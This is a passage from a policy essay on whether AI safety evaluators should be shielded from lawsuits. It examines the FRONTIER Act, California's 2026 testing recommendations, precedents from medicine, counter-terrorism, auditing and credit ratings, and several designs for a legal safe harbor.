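The immunity does not apply in the delay case because no catastrophe occurred, so a developer that lost $300 million because of a scoring error could still sue. The bill would therefore remove much of an evaluator's liability for wrongly clearing a model, but not its liability for wrongly ruling that a model crossed a threshold. This would give evaluators a stronger financial reason to clear a model when the evidence is ambiguous.

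Under the licensing rules, by contrast, the Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. Fathom (2026) praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable and cites this revocation power. Losing a licence could hurt an IVO more than a modest damages award. But revocation does not compensate the patients, and it deters little if the IVO can close and its staff can find work elsewhere. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but the civil penalties in the same section apply to developers.

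The immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs, so some evaluators may get no protection. The bill also requires an annual compliance audit for a wider group of developers, those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, and these auditors need no licence. An IVO can also hire specialists to do part of an assessment, and the specialists take on all of the IVO's obligations for that work. A specialist could argue that it shares the immunity because the bill makes it "stand in the place of" the IVO. If that argument failed, victims of an AI-assisted biological attack could sue a small biology group that ran the tests but not the larger IVO that hired it.

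Section 9 would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including outside audits. That seems to threaten Illinois's requirement that developers hire an auditor more than it threatens California's auditor law, AB 1405, which mainly regulates the auditors. The section would not displace generally applicable state laws, so ordinary negligence law would still govern a claim against an unlicensed evaluator.

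The bill may never become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action as of early September. In late November, Tam's *United States* described several congressional proposals on AI safety, none of which had become law. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. But the bill has a powerful supporter in OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

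### California's recommendations of November 2026

Governor Newsom's November recommendations for mandatory testing would give licensed evaluators a larger role. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the evaluators would turn state standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. If state officials ordered a developer to halt a model, the order would stay in force while a court reviewed it. The recommendations are not binding and would need the legislature's approval.

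The summaries by UA.News, Random Lengths News and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mention no proposal on evaluators' liability, though the full report may contain one. The subject was apparently not a priority. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the governor's September order asked for advice on on-site auditors, outside checks of safety filings, emergency shutdowns and incident reporting. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) criticised an earlier state report for giving no substantive consideration to AI companies' liability to the public.

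If California adopted the recommendations without a liability rule, ordinary law would apply and evaluators would face more risk than they do now. An evaluator can owe a duty to a regulator that receives its report in order to act on it. If an evaluator wrongly found that a model had crossed a threshold, the state could also order a shutdown, and the evaluator could then no longer argue that the developer chose to delay.

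CalMatters reports that the state's experts recommend extending whistleblower protection to contractors. This could shield an evaluator's staff from retaliation for reporting a danger, but it would not protect the evaluator from a lawsuit over a mistaken finding.

### Precedents in other professions

Hospitals ask committees of doctors to judge whether a colleague is competent, and a doctor who loses the right to treat patients may sue the committee. The US Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects the reviewers from most damages claims on four conditions:

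- They reasonably believed that they were furthering the quality of care.
- They made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts.
- They gave the doctor fair notice and a fair procedure.
- They reasonably believed that the facts justified their decision.

Courts presume that the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems*, a jury awarded a cardiologist more than $360 million after a Dallas hospital temporarily restricted his work. The trial judge cut the award to $22.5 million, and the Fifth Circuit threw it out in 2008, holding that the act can protect reviewers even if their conclusions later prove wrong.

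Like the cardiologist, the developer in the delay case lost income because an expert reviewer found a danger that may not have existed. The hospital's patients are like a doctor's patients, and the 1986 act expressly preserves patients' rights to sue over negligent care. The act is the best model for protecting evaluators from suits by developers but not from suits by injured people.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects companies that sell anti-terrorism products and services. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the seller's liability for an act of terrorism cannot exceed the amount of insurance that the department requires it to carry. A similar rule for AI evaluators would guarantee victims at least some money, because evaluators would have to carry insurance equal to the limit on their liability. However, the act covers only events that meet its definition of terrorism,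 and the department examines each product before approving it. An AI version would need an agency able to judge testing methods that change every few months.

Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for gross negligence. Auditors of smaller companies have lower caps, and no auditor can reduce a cap by contract. In 2021, parliament raised the cap for listed companies from €4 million after the payments company Wirecard collapsed and €1.9 billion in its audited accounts turned out not to exist. A fixed cap can become hard to defend after such a scandal. It also has to be low enough to protect evaluators, since paying €16 million would take most of the $20 million owned by the evaluator in the hypothetical cases.

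From 1982 until Congress repealed it in 2010, the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted recognised rating agencies from liability as named experts in securities filings. After the repeal, the agencies refused to be named, and the SEC's staff responded by suspending the requirement to disclose ratings, first for a few months and then indefinitely. The agencies thus avoided the liability that Congress had meant to impose on them.

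A government that requires evaluations should check that evaluators will accept the liability that comes with them. But protection from lawsuits did not make credit rating agencies candid. Rule 436(g) shielded them from expert liability under the Securities Act when they gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that later collapsed.

### Four designs in the two invented cases

Suppose a court finds the evaluator negligent, but not grossly negligent, in both cases. The evaluator has $20 million in assets, no insurance and no contractual cap on its liability. The table shows the most each claimant could collect from it.

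| Statute | Developer in the delay case | Patients in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | $20 million | $20 million |
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Immunity except for gross negligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap of $5 million per evaluation | $5 million | $5 million, less other claimants' shares |
| Protection only from developer suits | Nothing | $20 million |

Full immunity is simple and saves the most in legal fees. But it protects an evaluator that never looked at its results as fully as one that checked everything, and it makes the patients depend entirely on the developer's ability to pay.

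An exception for gross negligence is fairer in principle but expensive to apply. A developer with $300 million at stake will allege gross negligence, and the evaluator could spend $2 million proving that its mistake was not grossly negligent. The FRONTIER Act's own exception reduces these legal costs by barring claimants from demanding an IVO's documents until a judge has decided whether to dismiss the case. However, this also makes it hard to prove what the evaluator's staff knew.

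The exception would seldom help the patients. Making only one attempt at each task may be careless, but a court is unlikely to call it an extreme departure from ordinary practice while many evaluators do the same.

A damages cap lets every claimant recover something and makes the evaluator's risk easier to insure. But if a single cap covers all claims arising from one evaluation, injured people have to share it with other claimants. Suppose the cap is $5 million, and injured patients claim $50 million, an insurer $10 million and a bank $5 million. If the money is divided in proportion to the claims, the patients receive about $3.8 million. A legislature could avoid this by excluding personal injury claims from the cap or by requiring that injured people be paid first.

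Protecting evaluators only from suits by developers seems the best of the four designs. A developer can check the finding, repeat the tests and absorb a loss more easily than a patient can. However, like a full contractual waiver, this design encourages evaluators to declare a threshold crossed when in doubt. The statute could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover its fee for careless work and full damages for a finding the evaluator knew was false. A contract can achieve much the same result, but a statute would also cover evaluators that have no contract and those the state assigns to a developer that refuses to agree to a liability cap.

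The drafters would have to decide whether a developer sued by patients can make the evaluator contribute to the damages. If a jury held the evaluator 20% responsible for the $50 million in injuries, the developer could seek $10 million from it. Allowing that claim would restore part of the liability that the statute was meant to remove. Blocking it would make a solvent developer pay everything, which is defensible because the developer earned the profits from the release. The patients should still be able to sue the evaluator directly if the developer cannot pay.

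No American statute would settle claims brought in foreign courts. The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers liability under federal and state law, so if a criminal attacked a hospital in Lyon, a French court could still apply French law to the patients' claim against the evaluator.

### Conditions for protection

If a safe harbor requires reasonable care, it adds little, because an evaluator that took reasonable care is not negligent in the first place. The conditions should be things that a judge can check early and cheaply. For protection from developer suits, four seem sensible:

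- No payment or future work depended on the result, and the evaluator disclosed its funding, including free credits from the developer.
- The evaluator fixed its scoring rule before the test. Its report states the model version, the number of attempts and any limits on access.
- The evaluator kept its transcripts and let the developer inspect them before publication.
- If the evaluator found an error later, it promptly told everyone who had received the report.

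Record-keeping is the most important condition for a safe harbor. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires IVOs and developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it lets developers stop auditors from taking notes or copies during its compliance audits. A developer should not be able to defeat an evaluator's safe harbor by refusing to let the evaluator keep evidence, so the evaluator should also meet the condition if the developer agreed to preserve the records itself.

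In the delay case, an evaluator that met these conditions would be protected from liability despite its scoring error. The developer would have had the transcripts before publication and could have found the failed intrusions itself. If the evaluator had refused to share the transcripts, it would lose the protection and face an ordinary contract or negligence claim.

An evaluator claiming the safe harbor should have to prove that it met the conditions, since it holds most of the evidence. The developer would then have to prove that the evaluator knew the finding was false. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 instead presumes that the reviewers acted properly and requires the doctor to prove otherwise. Hospital committees follow established procedures that justify this presumption, but AI evaluators do not yet have such procedures.

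### Candour, compensation and care

Supporters of a safe harbor argue that fear of lawsuits makes experts less candid. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even competent evaluators will therefore make mistakes, and an evaluator that could lose all its assets over a mistake may report only scores, without its judgment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's existing frontier AI law as a way to produce evidence about risks for future policy. An evaluator's judgment in a close case is some of the most useful evidence of this kind.

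Liability can also discourage corrections. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable assessment is no longer valid. An IVO that expects this report to be the main evidence against it in a lawsuit has a reason to delay that determination. A legislature could address this without granting immunity by barring claimants from using a prompt correction as proof that the original work was careless. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs a defendant makes after an accident.

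The main objection to immunity is that it makes injured people bear losses that somebody else caused. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis adds that immunity removes a reason to be careful. That argument concerned developers but applies to evaluators too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Immunity for evaluators could have that effect if developers used evaluators' clearances to defend themselves in court and nobody was liable for mistakes in those clearances.

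Full immunity is harder to justify for moderate harm than for the enormous losses that the FRONTIER Act covers. In a $1 billion catastrophe, victims would lose little from an evaluator's immunity, because an evaluator with $20 million could pay only 2% of the losses. In the hospital case, the same $20 million would cover 40% of the patients' damages, and it might be the only money available if the developer were bankrupt. Even for catastrophic losses, Congress could require developers to pay into a compensation fund in return for the evaluators' immunity.

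There is some evidence from medicine on whether legal immunity makes professionals less careful. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent treatment but their family members can. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health. This suggests that some care that doctors provide for fear of lawsuits has little value.

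But doctors see the results of their work every day, and military hospitals can discipline them without lawsuits. An AI evaluator may clear models for years before anybody learns that a clearance was wrong. Auditing is a closer comparison. After Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors, auditors gave fewer warnings about struggling companies. Until somebody regularly repeats a sample of evaluators' tests, the risk that injured people will sue is one of the few reasons for an evaluator to look harder before it clears a model.
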